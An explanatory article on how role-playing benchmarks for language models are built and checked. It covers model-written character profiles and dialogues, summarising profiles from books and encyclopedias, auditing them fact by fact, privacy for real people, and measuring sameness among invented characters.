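# Model-written character profiles and dialogues in benchmarks: making them, checking them and judging their scores

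## What a role-playing benchmark contains and which parts a model writes

A role-playing agent is a language model instructed or trained to speak and act as a particular character. The character can be Harry Potter, the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai, or a retired Dublin firefighter invented for the prompt. A role-playing benchmark measures how well a model does this, using a set of characters and conversations and a method for scoring the replies. People can write the characters and conversations or collect them from books, but many benchmark builders now have a strong language model write them, often along with the reference answers against which every other model is judged. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also means that the same model, or a closely related one, may later be tested on the benchmark or score the replies.

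Role-playing products existed before most of the benchmarks that test role-playing. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), a survey of the field, lists game characters, virtual presenters, tutors and companions among the uses. According to a May 2025 industry report cited in the survey, Character.AI, a chatbot service built around such characters, had over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. Social scientists also use role-playing agents to simulate people.

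A model can write well and still fail at playing a character. The survey describes personalities that drift or collapse over a long conversation. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes a related failure, in which an agent starts giving generic replies even though the character description is still in its context. A test of grammar or general knowledge would miss both failures, since a generic reply can be fluent and correct.

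### The parts of a test

Most role-playing benchmarks have the same few parts, though their names vary. The running example here is a benchmark from *MMRole* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2024), built with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One of its characters is Iron Man.

The character profile describes the character to the model. An MMRole profile has five parts: a brief introduction, personality, life story, main relationships and catchphrases. In Iron Man's profile, the life story begins when he inherits Stark Industries, includes his kidnapping in Afghanistan and ends when he dies defeating Thanos.

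The scene establishes where the character is and what is happening. In MMRole the scene is an image, because the benchmark tests multimodal agents, which process both images and text. Other benchmarks describe the scene in text. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for building custom role-playing benchmarks. Each scene has a background and a motivation for the characters. The system also marks every entry in the tested character's profile as public or private, so that the other characters cannot respond to things they could not know.

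Then comes the dialogue history, the lines exchanged so far. The last of them is the question, a term that here covers any line the character must answer. Dai and colleagues write the task for a conversation with a human user as

mₙ = MRPA(I, P, D), where D = [h₁, m₁, h₂, m₂, …, hₙ].

MRPA is the multimodal role-playing agent, I is the image, P is the profile and D is the history, in which each h is a line from the human and each m is a line from the character. The tested model writes only mₙ. The test supplies all the earlier lines, including the character's. In MMRole, GPT-4 wrote those lines, so the tested model continues a conversation in which another model has already established how the character speaks.

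The last part of a benchmark is the scoring, in which a judge, now usually another language model, compares the tested model's response with a stored one, called a reference answer. Builders disagree about how much authority a reference answer should have. In *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a study of characters who change over long dialogues, the judge treats the reference answer as an illustration of the kind of moment (humorous or emotional, for example) and accepts other good replies. Song and colleagues rely more heavily on reference answers and store several for one question, one for each phase of a character's development. In their example, a former bully contacts Harry Potter after ten years and asks for help. The early Harry should refuse, the middle one hesitate and the late one agree, so a reply that suits Harry in one phase can be wrong for another.

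Some benchmarks don't use a judge to score replies. Most of the roughly 6,000 questions in *SocialBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) are multiple choice, and the memory questions only require the reply to contain certain keywords. This makes scoring cheap and repeatable, but the scores don't measure how the model would phrase a reply itself.

### Four jobs for a model

A role-playing benchmark can use language models in four ways. The writer model produces profiles, dialogues and questions. A model can also produce the reference answers, which is a separate use because a builder could pair model-written questions with answers from a novel. The judge model scores the responses of the tested model, whose ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

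One model often does several of these jobs. In MMRole, GPT-4 was the writer, the source of the reference answers and the first judge, and the closely related GPT-4 Turbo was among the tested models. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to produce the baseline replies and to judge other models' replies against them. ArcANE's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is also one of the six models under test. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used five models to write its dialogues, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also tested all five.

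This is probably just for convenience. A builder wants the best available model for each job, and at any given time that tends to be the same model.

### MMRole, a design from 2024

MMRole has 85 characters. Going by the published list, 46 come from existing fiction, such as the Avengers and the Monkey King of *Journey to the West*, and 14 are historical or public figures, such as Socrates and Steve Jobs. These 60 are established characters, already documented in public sources. The other 25 were made up for the benchmark. Dai and colleagues added them because a model cannot play an unknown person from memory and has to work from the profile.

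GPT-4 wrote nearly all the text. It summarised the profiles of established characters from Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. For invented characters, it wrote a short sketch of each person and then a full profile. It also produced 14,346 dialogues, in roughly equal numbers of three types: a character's single comment on an image, a conversation between a character and an unnamed human, and a conversation between two characters. GPT-4 wrote each conversation in one pass, including the human's lines. People checked the profiles and dialogues by hand. They also selected and annotated 193 images connected with particular characters, to go with about 10,800 everyday photographs from a public collection.

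Nearly all of this material is for training. Dai and colleagues used 14,052 of the dialogues to train a role-playing model, and the test has 294 samples. Of these, 216 concern the 72 characters that also appear in the training data, and 78 concern 13 characters held back to test whether skill carries over to new ones. That averages three test samples for each familiar character and six for each new one, which is enough for an overall ranking but very little evidence that a model plays Socrates better than Plato. A smaller judge model, trained on GPT-4's scores, scored the answers.

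### How the designs of 2026 differ

The strongest models in MMRole's ranking, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, are now several generations old. MMRole's design is also dated, mainly because it scores one reply to a fixed history. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that ends every message to a distressed user with a follow-up question. Each message looks attentive and scores well by itself, but a reader can see that the agent is repeating a formula only by looking at the whole conversation. They therefore have a second model play the user for ten turns and score the session as a whole. *AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also drops turn-taking. Two simulated people, each with a persona card and a shared scenario card, can send several messages in a row, wait, or let the conversation lapse. A judge model then applies a list of criteria without a reference answer.

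One weakness of free conversation is that it may never reach the points that matter. In *TRACE Bench*, the Kuaishou GameMind Lab (2026) took 95 published role-playing conversations of 102 messages each and broke the characters' profiles into 1,112 requirements. The conversations had touched on 73.74% of them. When a simulated user steered towards whatever was still untested, coverage rose to 99.91% within 65 messages, and the number of violations found rose from 24 to 185. The finished benchmark has 200 cases and 5,498 requirements. It uses a fixed checklist instead of reference answers, and the lab tested 26 models on it. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, both plays the user and fills in the checklist, so it combines the job of judge with what is in effect a fifth job, conversation partner.

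The lab's trials are also relevant to fixed histories like MMRole's. An early version of TRACE Bench opened every conversation with ready-made lines. Those lines were cited as evidence for 28.6% of the checklist items settled in the first round. The benchmark was partly scoring its own text, so the lab removed the opening.

Among newer multimodal tests, *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) requires the agent to reply with a picture of the character as well as words. Such changes have not reduced the share of benchmark content that models write. A generation workflow produced 122 of the 200 TRACE Bench cases, and when a model plays the user, it writes the user's half of the conversation too.

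### Alternatives to a writer model

Dialogue from books and scripts is in character by definition, because the character's author wrote it. It is also plentiful. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books.

Dialogue is hard to extract from novels. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), who built Chinese-language character models in *CharacterGLM*, met five obstacles. The surrounding situation is difficult to cut out or summarise, third parties interrupt, profiles of both speakers are hard to extract automatically, one character may make several statements in a single turn, and gestures carry some of the meaning. They abandoned automatic extraction and had workers do it instead. Chen and colleagues later gave that task to GPT-4, so even a benchmark drawn from books can be partly produced by a model.

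Copyright is the other constraint. According to the survey by Wang, Chen and Xiao, the ownership of novels, scripts and anime is often unclear, which makes datasets based on them difficult to publish. One well-known collection of anime dialogue is available only to researchers. A source work also supplies only the situations that occur in it. In MMRole, Iron Man comments on a stock photograph, which he does in no film script, so the benchmark could hardly have taken its dialogues from the films. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) avoids this problem by taking both its words and its pictures from the first season of *Friends*, with 240 scenes matched to the video.

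Crowd workers can play characters who have no existing dialogue, and their lines sound natural. Zhou and colleagues paired workers, with one playing the character and consulting an encyclopedia, and the other playing a user or a second character. They released part of this material, 1,034 dialogues with 250 characters. They also had GPT-4 write dialogues and paid workers to reword the Chinese text, which often read like formal prose. But human players get tired. In *When Crowd Meets Persona* (2023), hired actors each kept up a persona for about 300 conversations of some 15 turns, and some stopped because they were tired or found the other person eerie.

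Experts offer the most control over quality but the least volume, and builders mostly use them for checking. To get human scores for just eight characters, Zhang and colleagues had three professional annotators hold 50-turn conversations with each of five models. Song and colleagues had three people review the character developments in their five evaluation novels and used model critics for the twelve training novels.

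A writer model is very cheap by comparison. *MetaPersona* (2026) reports that 1,000 personas written by GPT-5.2 cost between $2.27 and $8.52, depending on the method. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports a much higher cost of about $0.30 each for GPT-5.4 profiles of real survey respondents. Those personas stand in for survey participants and may be shorter or longer than a benchmark profile, but at these rates MMRole's 85 profiles would cost between about $0.20 and $26. Models can also write large numbers of dialogues. RoleBench, an early benchmark written largely by models, has 168,000 for 100 profiles by the count in *PersonaArena* (2026). A benchmark's makers can also specify the kinds of character they want a model to write, which they can't do with existing novels. Zhou and colleagues left slots in their prompts for gender and type of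 character, and filled them so as to keep the set balanced.

Benchmark builders often mix sources. SocialBench combines extracts from novels and scripts, users' chats from role-playing platforms, conversations between users and GPT-4 Turbo, and dialogues that a model wrote alone. The case for having a model write the material is strongest when no other source exists, as with invented characters or unfamiliar images, and weaker for an established character whose words are on record.

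Every part of a test can bring in errors of its own, whoever writes it. The table takes MMRole as the example.

| Part | Where MMRole got it | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Character profile | GPT-4, from encyclopedia articles or from scratch | False or missing facts; invented people who resemble one another or a stereotype |
| Scene | Public photographs and hand-picked images | A situation that gives the character nothing to react to |
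| Dialogue history | GPT-4 | Stilted speech; a ready-made voice for the tested model to copy |
| Question | GPT-4 | Large parts of the profile left untested |
| Reference answer | GPT-4 | One model's habits become the standard |
| Judge | GPT-4, then a smaller model trained on its scores | Higher marks for writing that resembles the judge's own |
| The published set as a whole | Released openly | Contamination: a tested model has already met the material, or something close to it, in training |

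## Summarising profiles of fictional characters and real people

Iron Man's story is on record at much greater length than any prompt could use. For an established character like him, the writer model's job is to cut the record down to about a page without getting it wrong. The usual procedure has five steps, although builders do not always complete the last one:

1. Choose a source text, such as an encyclopedia article, a fan-written wiki or the original book.
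2. Fix a schema, meaning the list of fields that every profile has to fill.
3. Have the model fill those fields from the source text and not from memory.
4. Shorten the result to a length that the tested models can handle.
5. Check the final version against the source.

A mistake in the profile affects both the dialogues and the tested model's answers, because the writer model composes the dialogues from the profile and the tested model reads it before answering. If Iron Man's profile named the wrong person as his wife, a tested model could lose marks for giving the answer that matches the films.

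### Choosing a source and a schema

The online encyclopedias that Dai and colleagues used for MMRole cover real and fictional people in much the same format, and most articles are short enough for a model to process whole. But encyclopedias describe characters from the outside, so a profile can include facts that the character couldn't know. Iron Man's profile, for example, begins by calling him a central character in the Marvel Cinematic Universe and names the actor who plays him, Robert Downey Jr.

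Fandom, a collection of wikis that fans write about particular films, series and games, usually goes into more detail. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) used it to profile 109 characters from 34 well-known works in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They filtered out irrelevant text such as image codes and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise each character's page into a profile, averaging 622 words. Fan wikis can mix mistakes and speculation with the plot, and a model working only from the page cannot tell them apart.

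Working from the original book avoids these intermediaries. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling from Fictional Works*, using CroSS, a dataset of 126 novels. The novels average about 134,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Profiling their characters is difficult because of this length and because novelists often leave readers to work out what a character is like.

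A shared schema makes profiles comparable. Without one, Harry Potter's profile might cover his friendships and Voldemort's only his crimes, and a difference in their scores could come from what the profiles cover. MMRole's schema has the five parts described earlier, from brief introduction to catchphrases. CroSS covers attributes, relationships, events and personality. Jun and colleagues use 28 fields, including likes, moral principles and behaviour in a conflict, grouped under five headings.

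The 28-field schema has no field for a life story, and the CroSS schema has none for how a character talks. *AdaMARP* (2026), a framework for role-play with several agents, does have a speaking-style field, which calls for two to four specific descriptions of rhythm, tone and vocabulary. Anything a schema omits can reach the tested model only through the dialogue history or the model's own memory.

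A profile's layout seems to matter much less than its coverage. Jun and colleagues had a model rewrite every profile as continuous prose with the same content. Five role-playing models scored about the same with either version, and the small differences did not consistently favour either one.

A long schema also encourages the model to invent details, because an empty field looks incomplete even when a minor character has no recorded childhood or fears. AdaMARP's prompt addresses this by telling the model to leave fields blank for minor characters when the evidence doesn't support an entry.

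### Keeping the model to the supplied text

A benchmark builder can check a summary against its source only if the model summarised a known text rather than writing from memory. A model writing from memory can also mix versions of a character. Iron Man's story differs between comics, films and cartoons, and a model trained on all of them could easily combine them into one fluent profile.

An instruction to use only the source is easily undone by other parts of the same prompt. Jun and colleagues told the model to use only the supplied page. But they also asked for details in line with established canon if the character was well known, which lets the model draw on what it learned in training. If the name was unfamiliar, they asked for a psychologically plausible profile, which lets the model invent details.

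In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarise books better from the full text than from memory. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25 classics. For each book, each model wrote five summaries given only the title and author, and five given the full text and an instruction not to use prior knowledge. A judge model then compared all 25 pairings of the two kinds for completeness. A book's score could range from −25, if the summary from the text always won, to 25, if the summary from memory always won.

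On average, summaries written from the full text beat those written from memory, whichever model wrote them and whichever judged them, and for many books the margin was more than 20 points. But Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* from memory beat its summaries from the text by 19 to 25 points. Summaries from memory also won most of the comparisons for *Ulysses* and some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. When the researchers read a sample, they found that some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* from the full text were incomplete.

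These exceptions are a weak argument for relying on memory, because the judge had to decide which summary contained more, and an invented scene would have counted in a summary's favour. The exceptions do show that a model may not use all of a text it is given.

A builder can also measure how much a model learned about a book in training. *Think Before you Write* (Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller, 2026) includes a condition in which the model gets only a character's name and the book's title. If the model still describes the character well, a good summary of the book is poor evidence that the model read it.

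### Three ways to summarise a novel

Yuan and colleagues chose novels from 2022 and 2023 for this reason, and profiled the main character of each. The reference profiles in CroSS are based on SuperSummary, a website where literary experts publish summaries and character analyses. GPT-4 sorted the experts' analysis into the four parts of the schema but did not write it, and two annotators found no contradictions with the originals.

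In hierarchical merging, one of the three methods compared, the model summarises each chunk of 3,000 tokens without access to the earlier text. It then merges neighbouring summaries and repeats the merging until one profile remains. Working in chunks caused a problem in *Test-Time-Matching* (2025), a method for building role-playing agents from books. The model could give the same character different names in different places, and a later step to merge the names could still miss some.

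In incremental updating, the model writes a profile from the first chunk and revises it after each further chunk, compressing it whenever it grows too long. An average CroSS novel takes about 45 rounds, and in each one the model may correct an earlier misreading or lose information.

The third method supplies the whole book at once. GPT-4 Turbo could accept 128,000 tokens, so Yuan and colleagues tried this only on the 47 novels below 120,000 tokens. Another model, Llama-3-70B, scored every profile from 1 to 5 for factual agreement with the expert version, and its scores followed human ones fairly closely on a sample. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's results on the 47 novels. The last column comes from a separate test of motives, described below.

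| Method | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Average | Motives identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book in one go | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 3.95 | 56.79% |
| Hierarchical merging | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 3.69 | 51.85% |
| Incremental updating | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.62 | 61.11% |

Reading the whole book gave the most accurate profile on every part of the schema. Of the two methods that split the book into chunks, incremental updating did better than merging on events and worse on personality. The same pattern held on all 126 novels, where GPT-4 Turbo averaged 3.72 with merging and 3.60 with updating.

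Smaller models did much worse, mostly on plot. With merging, Vicuna-7B scored 3.08 for personality and only 1.40 for events. An account of events has to be right about the particular character, while a general description such as "determined but insecure" will fit many protagonists.

Yuan and colleagues sorted the errors into five types. The first type is mistaking one character for another. The novel *Trust* contains another novel, whose hero, Benjamin Rask, is based on Andrew Bevel, a man in the outer story. The model gave Rask some of Bevel's traits. The second type is getting a relationship wrong. In the example, a man named Benjamin helps to deliver his neighbour's son, and the generated profile misstated the connection.

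The third type, omission, can occur even when every sentence in a profile is true. One generated profile described Bobby's friendly relations with colleagues but left out the relationships the experts considered most important, those with his physicist father and with his sister, who has schizophrenia and dies by suicide.

The fourth type is misreading an event, often by missing a later revelation. In *The Housemaid's Secret*, Millie shoots a man she takes to be Douglas and then learns he was someone else. The model missed this twist and got the ending wrong. The last type is misjudging the character as a person. A generated profile described Ava as empathetic and eager for acceptance, but in the expert version she deceives people by pretending to be vulnerable and is willing to commit fraud.

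The last type is probably the most damaging for role-play. An agent given Ava's generated profile would be sincere in every scene where she should be lying, and would score well for this on a benchmark built on that profile.

### Whether a profile explains what a character does

The motive test measures whether a profile is useful as well as accurate. GPT-4 wrote 641 multiple-choice questions about why a character made a decision, and annotators kept 445. GPT-4 Turbo then answered them with the help of the character's profile. One question is about Nora Stephens, a literary agent who decides against a long-distance relationship. The options include a fear that such relationships fail and a wish to concentrate on her own growth.

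GPT-4 Turbo answered 57.75% of the questions correctly with a profile it had written by incremental updating, and 63.07% with the expert profile. People who used the expert profile answered 72.58% correctly. With all four parts of the profile removed, GPT-4 Turbo still answered 40.90% correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Compared with having no profile, the generated profile raised the model's accuracy by about 17 percentage points and the expert profile by about 22.

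The comparison slightly favours the expert profile, because GPT-4 wrote the questions from chapter summaries on the same website that supplied the expert analyses. A detail that the site's contributors thought important could therefore appear in both the questions and the profile. Summarising does not explain the larger gap, between the model and people who had the same profile, because the model had the information and drew less from it.

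Leaving events out of the generated profile lowered the score by 9.21 points, to 48.54%. Leaving out attributes, relationships or personality lowered it by less than one point in each case. With a profile containing only personality, the score was 42.62%, barely better than with no profile.

This is a good argument for keeping a life story in the schema, as MMRole does, but the questions are all about decisions in a plot, where knowing the plot helps. Iron Man's sense of humour may matter more than the story of his kidnapping when he comments on a photograph of a stranger's kitchen.

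The last column of the table is also a reason for caution about accuracy scores, because the most accurate method came second on motives. The column's percentages are consistent with 162 questions, which would put that method only seven answers behind incremental updating, so the order of the two could be due to chance. Across models and methods, Yuan and colleagues found that more accurate profiles did generally support better answers.

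### Results with newer models

These scores are out of date. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 accept about a million tokens, enough for even *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has close to half a million words. Builders no longer have to cut most novels into chunks, but they may still want to, because models can process a long input unevenly, as Gemini's trouble with *The Divine Comedy* suggests.

Papoudakis and colleagues returned to the CroSS novels in 2026 with 824 character descriptions instead of one per book, and added a second collection of 324 older books. One model reads the book in chunks and writes questions about the character, each with a short answer and a sentence or two of evidence. A second model then writes the description using both the book and these notes. With the notes, the descriptions were more accurate and more informative than those from strong long-context baselines.

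In the same experiments, having the model generate a long passage of reasoning before it answered made the descriptions less faithful to the book than no reasoning at all. This was less expected, because such reasoning, which many current models can produce, helps in mathematics. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones that benchmark builders prefer. The notes have a practical advantage with a model of any size, because a person can check a short answer and its evidence much faster than a paragraph of polished description.

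### Were MMRole's profiles rechecked?

Shortening a profile means summarising it again, which can introduce the same errors as the first summary. It can drop a qualification, merge two events, or reduce "after years of conflict, they married" to "they married". The final check therefore has to come after the profile has been shortened for the last time.

Dai and colleagues describe careful manual work on MMRole's profiles, in which checkers removed phrases typical of an AI assistant and people familiar with the characters corrected personalities and storylines. GPT-4 simplified all the profiles to fit the input limits of most models at the time. The paper mentions this simplification after the manual check and reports no further check of the shortened text, though there may have been one.

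In the published profile of Iron Man, Tony Stark has a strained relationship with his father and "a less detailed bond with his mother". A second reading should have caught the last phrase, since a bond can't be detailed. Most likely the source article had less about his mother, and GPT-4 turned that gap into a fact about the family. The harm is small because an agent could hardly act on the phrase, but the same mistake in a more important field would be hard to spot from the profile alone.

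### Auditing a profile fact by fact

Checking every profile against its source takes a long time, and models now do some of this work. Jun and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each profile into atomic facts, which are single statements that can be checked separately. For example, "Stark, a wealthy inventor, married Pepper Potts" contains at least three. The researchers cut the source into chunks of up to 1,200 words and retrieved the three chunks most similar in meaning to each fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether those chunks supported the fact.

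On average, a profile contained 153.3 atomic facts, of which 141.04 had support. Jun and colleagues report this as a precision of 0.92 and call the profiles highly faithful, though an average of about 12 facts per profile, or 8%, lacked support. These averages appear to include their 102 invented characters, whose profiles are a model's summaries of model-written stories, so the rate for established characters alone could differ somewhat.

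An unsupported fact may still be true. The evidence may be in a fourth chunk, or spread over several. Some fields also require a judgement that no source states outright, such as how neurotic a character is. The model may also have remembered true facts from elsewhere, which the prompt's reference to established canon would encourage. Twelve unsupported facts per profile is still a lot if a benchmark asks detailed questions, because any of them could become the basis of a reference answer.

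This kind of audit can't find omissions, because it checks only what is in the profile. Bobby's profile could score 100% without mentioning his sister. Finding omissions requires checking whether facts in the source appear in the profile. Papoudakis and colleagues test both whether the facts in a generated description agree with the human-written one and whether the generated description covers the facts in the human-written one.

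The audit also doesn't catch errors in the source. If a Fandom page has the wrong age for a character, a profile that repeats it still counts as faithful. A fact matched to the wrong person might pass too, since a passage about Bevel and a claim about Rask would look very similar. *LongNovel* (2026) is a benchmark for testing how well hallucinations, or unsupported statements, are detected in summaries of novels.

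Profiles can also leave out when each fact becomes true. Iron Man's profile includes his death, which happens only at the end of his story. *Staying In Character* (2026) uses the term factual overreach for an agent that states true facts its character has no access to. A profile without dates makes this more likely. If the scene is a still from an early Avengers film, an agent that mentions sacrificing itself to defeat Thanos is following the profile but describing something that hasn't happened yet.

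Newer designs tie a profile to a specific point in the story. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for simulating the world of a novel, starts from a snapshot of the character before any of the story's events. *ACTOR* (2026) supplies the character's current state and recent memories, and its prompt forbids using prior knowledge of the novel or making inferences about the future. A builder who keeps a single profile could at least note when in the story each fact becomes true, and an audit could then check those timings too.

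### Real people

A false sentence in a profile of a fictional character such as Thanos misrepresents a film, but in a profile of a real person it can be a false claim about somebody's life. MMRole's 14 real figures, who range from Socrates to Kobe Bryant, are all dead. This avoids several problems, though the relationships section can still mention living relatives.

Quotations are a particular risk because they circulate without their sources. Dai and colleagues checked catchphrases against BrainyQuote, a large quotation website. This can show that people commonly attribute a line to someone, but not that the person said it. Socrates, for example, left no writings, and most of the words attributed to him come from Plato, who is also a character in MMRole. "I know that I know nothing" is a later paraphrase of a passage in Plato's *Apology*. A careful profile would cite a speech, letter or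 recording for each quotation and leave out any that can't be sourced this way.

A genuine quotation can still be in the wrong field of a profile. The four catchphrases in Li Bai's profile are couplets from his poems, and nothing suggests that he used them in conversation. A model that treats them as habitual phrases will have him recite his own verse in response to a stranger's holiday photo, and a judge looking for catchphrases may give the model extra marks for it.

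Facts about living people also go out of date. A profile can be accurate when the builder saves it and wrong a month later, after an election, a divorce or a change of mind. If the tested model learned the newer fact in training, the benchmark will mark a correct answer as an error. Builders can easily fix this by putting a date on the profile and setting the conversation on that date.

Privacy is a harder problem. For SocialBench, Chen and colleagues reviewed profiles by hand for contradictions and invented knowledge, and excluded personal information such as phone numbers and home addresses. This removes the most obvious dangers, but a summary can still bring together details about someone's health, family and legal troubles that were scattered over many pages. The schema can make this worse. Fields for negative traits, moral standards and ability to control emotions are harmless for a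 fictional character such as Professor Moriarty, but for a living person they require a model to produce something close to a psychological assessment without that person's consent. Jun and colleagues, who profiled only fictional characters, note that adapting their method to real people would require explicit consent and stronger protections.

The last risk is that readers could mistake simulated dialogue for the actual statements of a real person, living or dead. MMRole contains conversations in which Steve Jobs and Stephen Hawking comment on photographs they never saw. Dai and colleagues warn of this confusion and say that publishers must label such material as simulated. A notice in the paper won't be enough, because people copy datasets in pieces. The label has to be in every record, next to the speaker's name.

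## Inventing characters without repetition and stereotype

Dai and colleagues added invented characters like Henry O'Malley, the retired Dublin firefighter, to MMRole mainly so that a tested model would have to rely on the profile instead of its memory. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues require the invented characters in FURINA to overlap as little as possible with public figures and known fictional characters. Invented characters also have no privacy to protect, and nobody can confuse their simulated lines with things they really said.

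A model has no prior knowledge of an invented character, but it can still use knowledge the character wouldn't have. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) describes RPEval, a benchmark of about 3,000 invented characters. One of them is Ilya Petrov, a monk in a remote Russian monastery in 1125. When GPT-4o played Petrov and another character asked who directed *Inception*, it answered in a tone that suited a monk but named Christopher Nolan. GPT-4o passed only 5.81% of such tests, compared with 59.75% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

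Stereotypes can also let a model rely on outside knowledge instead of the profile. In MMRole, GPT-4 made Sofia Rodriguez, a 47-year-old from Buenos Aires, a tango instructor with a "passionate and fiery" personality. A tested model could guess much of that from her name and city, so a good score for playing her is weak evidence that it used her profile. A builder can check for this by giving a model only a character's name, age and origin and asking it to guess the rest, much as Papoudakis and colleagues did with a character's name and a book's title.

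Repeating characters makes a benchmark smaller than it looks. If 10 of its 20 characters are variations on one kindly artist, it has in effect 11 characters, and a model that happens to play kindly artists well will score too high.

### Four ways to invent a cast

MMRole's procedure leaves the most decisions to the writer model. Dai and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for 20 short identities in a single call. They requested equal numbers of males and females, ages above five and below 80, culturally appropriate names, a different personality for each character, and as many different situations as possible to reflect the diversity of human society. GPT-4 then expanded each identity into a full profile, with strengths and weaknesses, fears, named friends or relatives, and catchphrases.

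Writing all the identities in a single call lets GPT-4 avoid repeats, such as a second tango instructor, because the earlier identities are still in its context. But the second stage loses this advantage, because the prompt for each expansion contains only one character's identity. Two characters who start out different can easily end up with the same childhood setback and the same encouraging catchphrase. The method also doesn't scale well, since one call can't produce 3,000 careful identities.

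El Boudouri and colleagues needed thousands of characters. They first considered having a language model invent them, but found that it had limited creativity and "kept producing the same profiles", though they give no measurement of this. Instead, they used a program to generate a set of attributes for each character: name, age, gender, race (which includes elves and robots), likes and dislikes, personality traits, height, weight, and eye and hair colour. GPT-4o then turned these sets into 3,125 descriptions, each addressed to the character as "you".

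A model would be unlikely to invent some of these characters unprompted. Almhil, for example, is a Moon Elf warrior born aboard a ship, whose parents, a miner and a town crier, are both evil. But the program varies only the facts, so the descriptions still share GPT-4o's habitual phrasing. In the published examples, a 28-year-old woman who longs to marry has "an ambition that pushes you through every challenge", a corrupt detective has an "ambition [that] fuels everything you do", and Almhil's life is "a tapestry". A tested model that takes its character's voice from these descriptions will get much the same voice for all three.

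Wu and colleagues create a fictional world before its characters. Several language models generate themes, from which the pipeline develops a world, then several characters who belong in it, and finally a scene and a dialogue between them. They reason that a believable character needs memories, relationships and a view of the world, which a list of traits doesn't supply. Using several models also avoids relying on the themes that one model produces most often.

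At each step a model reviews and revises the work for logic, narrative coherence and fluency. A well-written copy of an earlier character would pass all three checks. This matters little for FURINA's own benchmark, which has only ten invented characters, five Chinese and five English, because a person can compare ten profiles directly. It would matter more if someone used the same pipeline to make a thousand. The finished characters are also placed in scenes from 180 published books, so a tested model may still have memorized details about the characters it talks to.

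Jun and colleagues combine random attributes with a story. Their procedure for 102 invented characters has four steps:

1. A program picks values at random for nine demographic attributes, a personality description and a story setting.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates each combination from 1 to 10 for internal consistency, and only those with at least 8 go forward.
3. Another model, GPT-oss-120B, writes a long story about three of the surviving characters, followed by an episode about each one.
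4. Claude summarises each episode into the same 28-field profile that the established characters have.

The story makes the invented and established profiles comparable, because every profile is then a summary of a longer text. The invented profiles average 551 words, about 70 fewer than the established ones. The story also has to connect the random attributes. However, the story prompt requires a meaningful conflict and some growth or revelation for the characters, so all 34 stories are likely to follow a similar arc. This procedure will rarely produce characters who never learn anything, although such people are common in life and would be useful in a benchmark.

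| Procedure | What the builder fixes | What the writer model decides | Protection against sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRole | Gender balance, age range, headings | Countries, jobs, temperaments and all details | One shared call, with an instruction to vary |
| RPEval | Names, traits, tastes and looks, through a program | How the attributes fit together, and the wording | Generated attributes |
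| FURINA | Order of the steps, requirement of originality | Themes, worlds and everything about the characters | Themes from several models |
| Jun and colleagues | Ten personal attributes and a setting, through a program | Events, relationships, motives and details | Random attributes |

A program can also leave out some kinds of people, but its omissions are easier to see. Jun and colleagues' list of ages runs from 21 to 83 and their list of genders has two entries, so their cast cannot include a child or a non-binary person. Anyone who reads the lists can see this, but if GPT-4 never invents a farmer, nobody will notice without counting the characters' occupations.

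### Measuring sameness

Counting repeated names and occupations is the simplest check. No first name or surname repeats among the 20 English-language names in MMRole. Grouping the surnames by origin reveals more. Three are Indian (Patel, Krishnan and Singh) and two are Irish, but none is distinctively sub-Saharan African. Names can also repeat between benchmarks. MMRole has a Dimitri Petrov and RPEval has an Ilya Petrov, though Petrov is a common surname, so this could be a coincidence.

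Checking for exact matches misses most of what makes characters alike. Dai and colleagues published five of their identities, chosen at random, and no two share a job. The table shows which of four broader features each character has (1 for yes, 0 for no).

| Character | Identity in brief | Artistic pursuit | Sport | Technology | Public or community service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia Rodriguez, 47, Buenos Aires | Tango instructor, active in community events | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
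| Takumi Nakamura, 22, Kyoto | Robotics graduate who wants to help in disaster recovery | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Henry O'Malley, 74, Dublin | Retired firefighter who writes children's books | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Luca Bianchi, 12, Rome | School soccer star who plays the piano | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatima Zahra, 38, Casablanca | Poet and painter who runs art workshops for women | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row of numbers is a vector, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

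cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For rows of ones and zeros, cosine similarity is the number of features two characters share, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of features they each have. Sofia and Takumi share one feature and have two each, so their similarity is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. Sofia, Henry and Fatima have identical rows, so each pair among them scores 1. The average over all ten pairs is 0.6.

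A third measure is coverage, the number of possible feature combinations that appear in the cast. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations. Five characters could cover five of them, but these five cover only three. The cast therefore has no repeated jobs, but its average similarity is fairly high and its coverage is poor.

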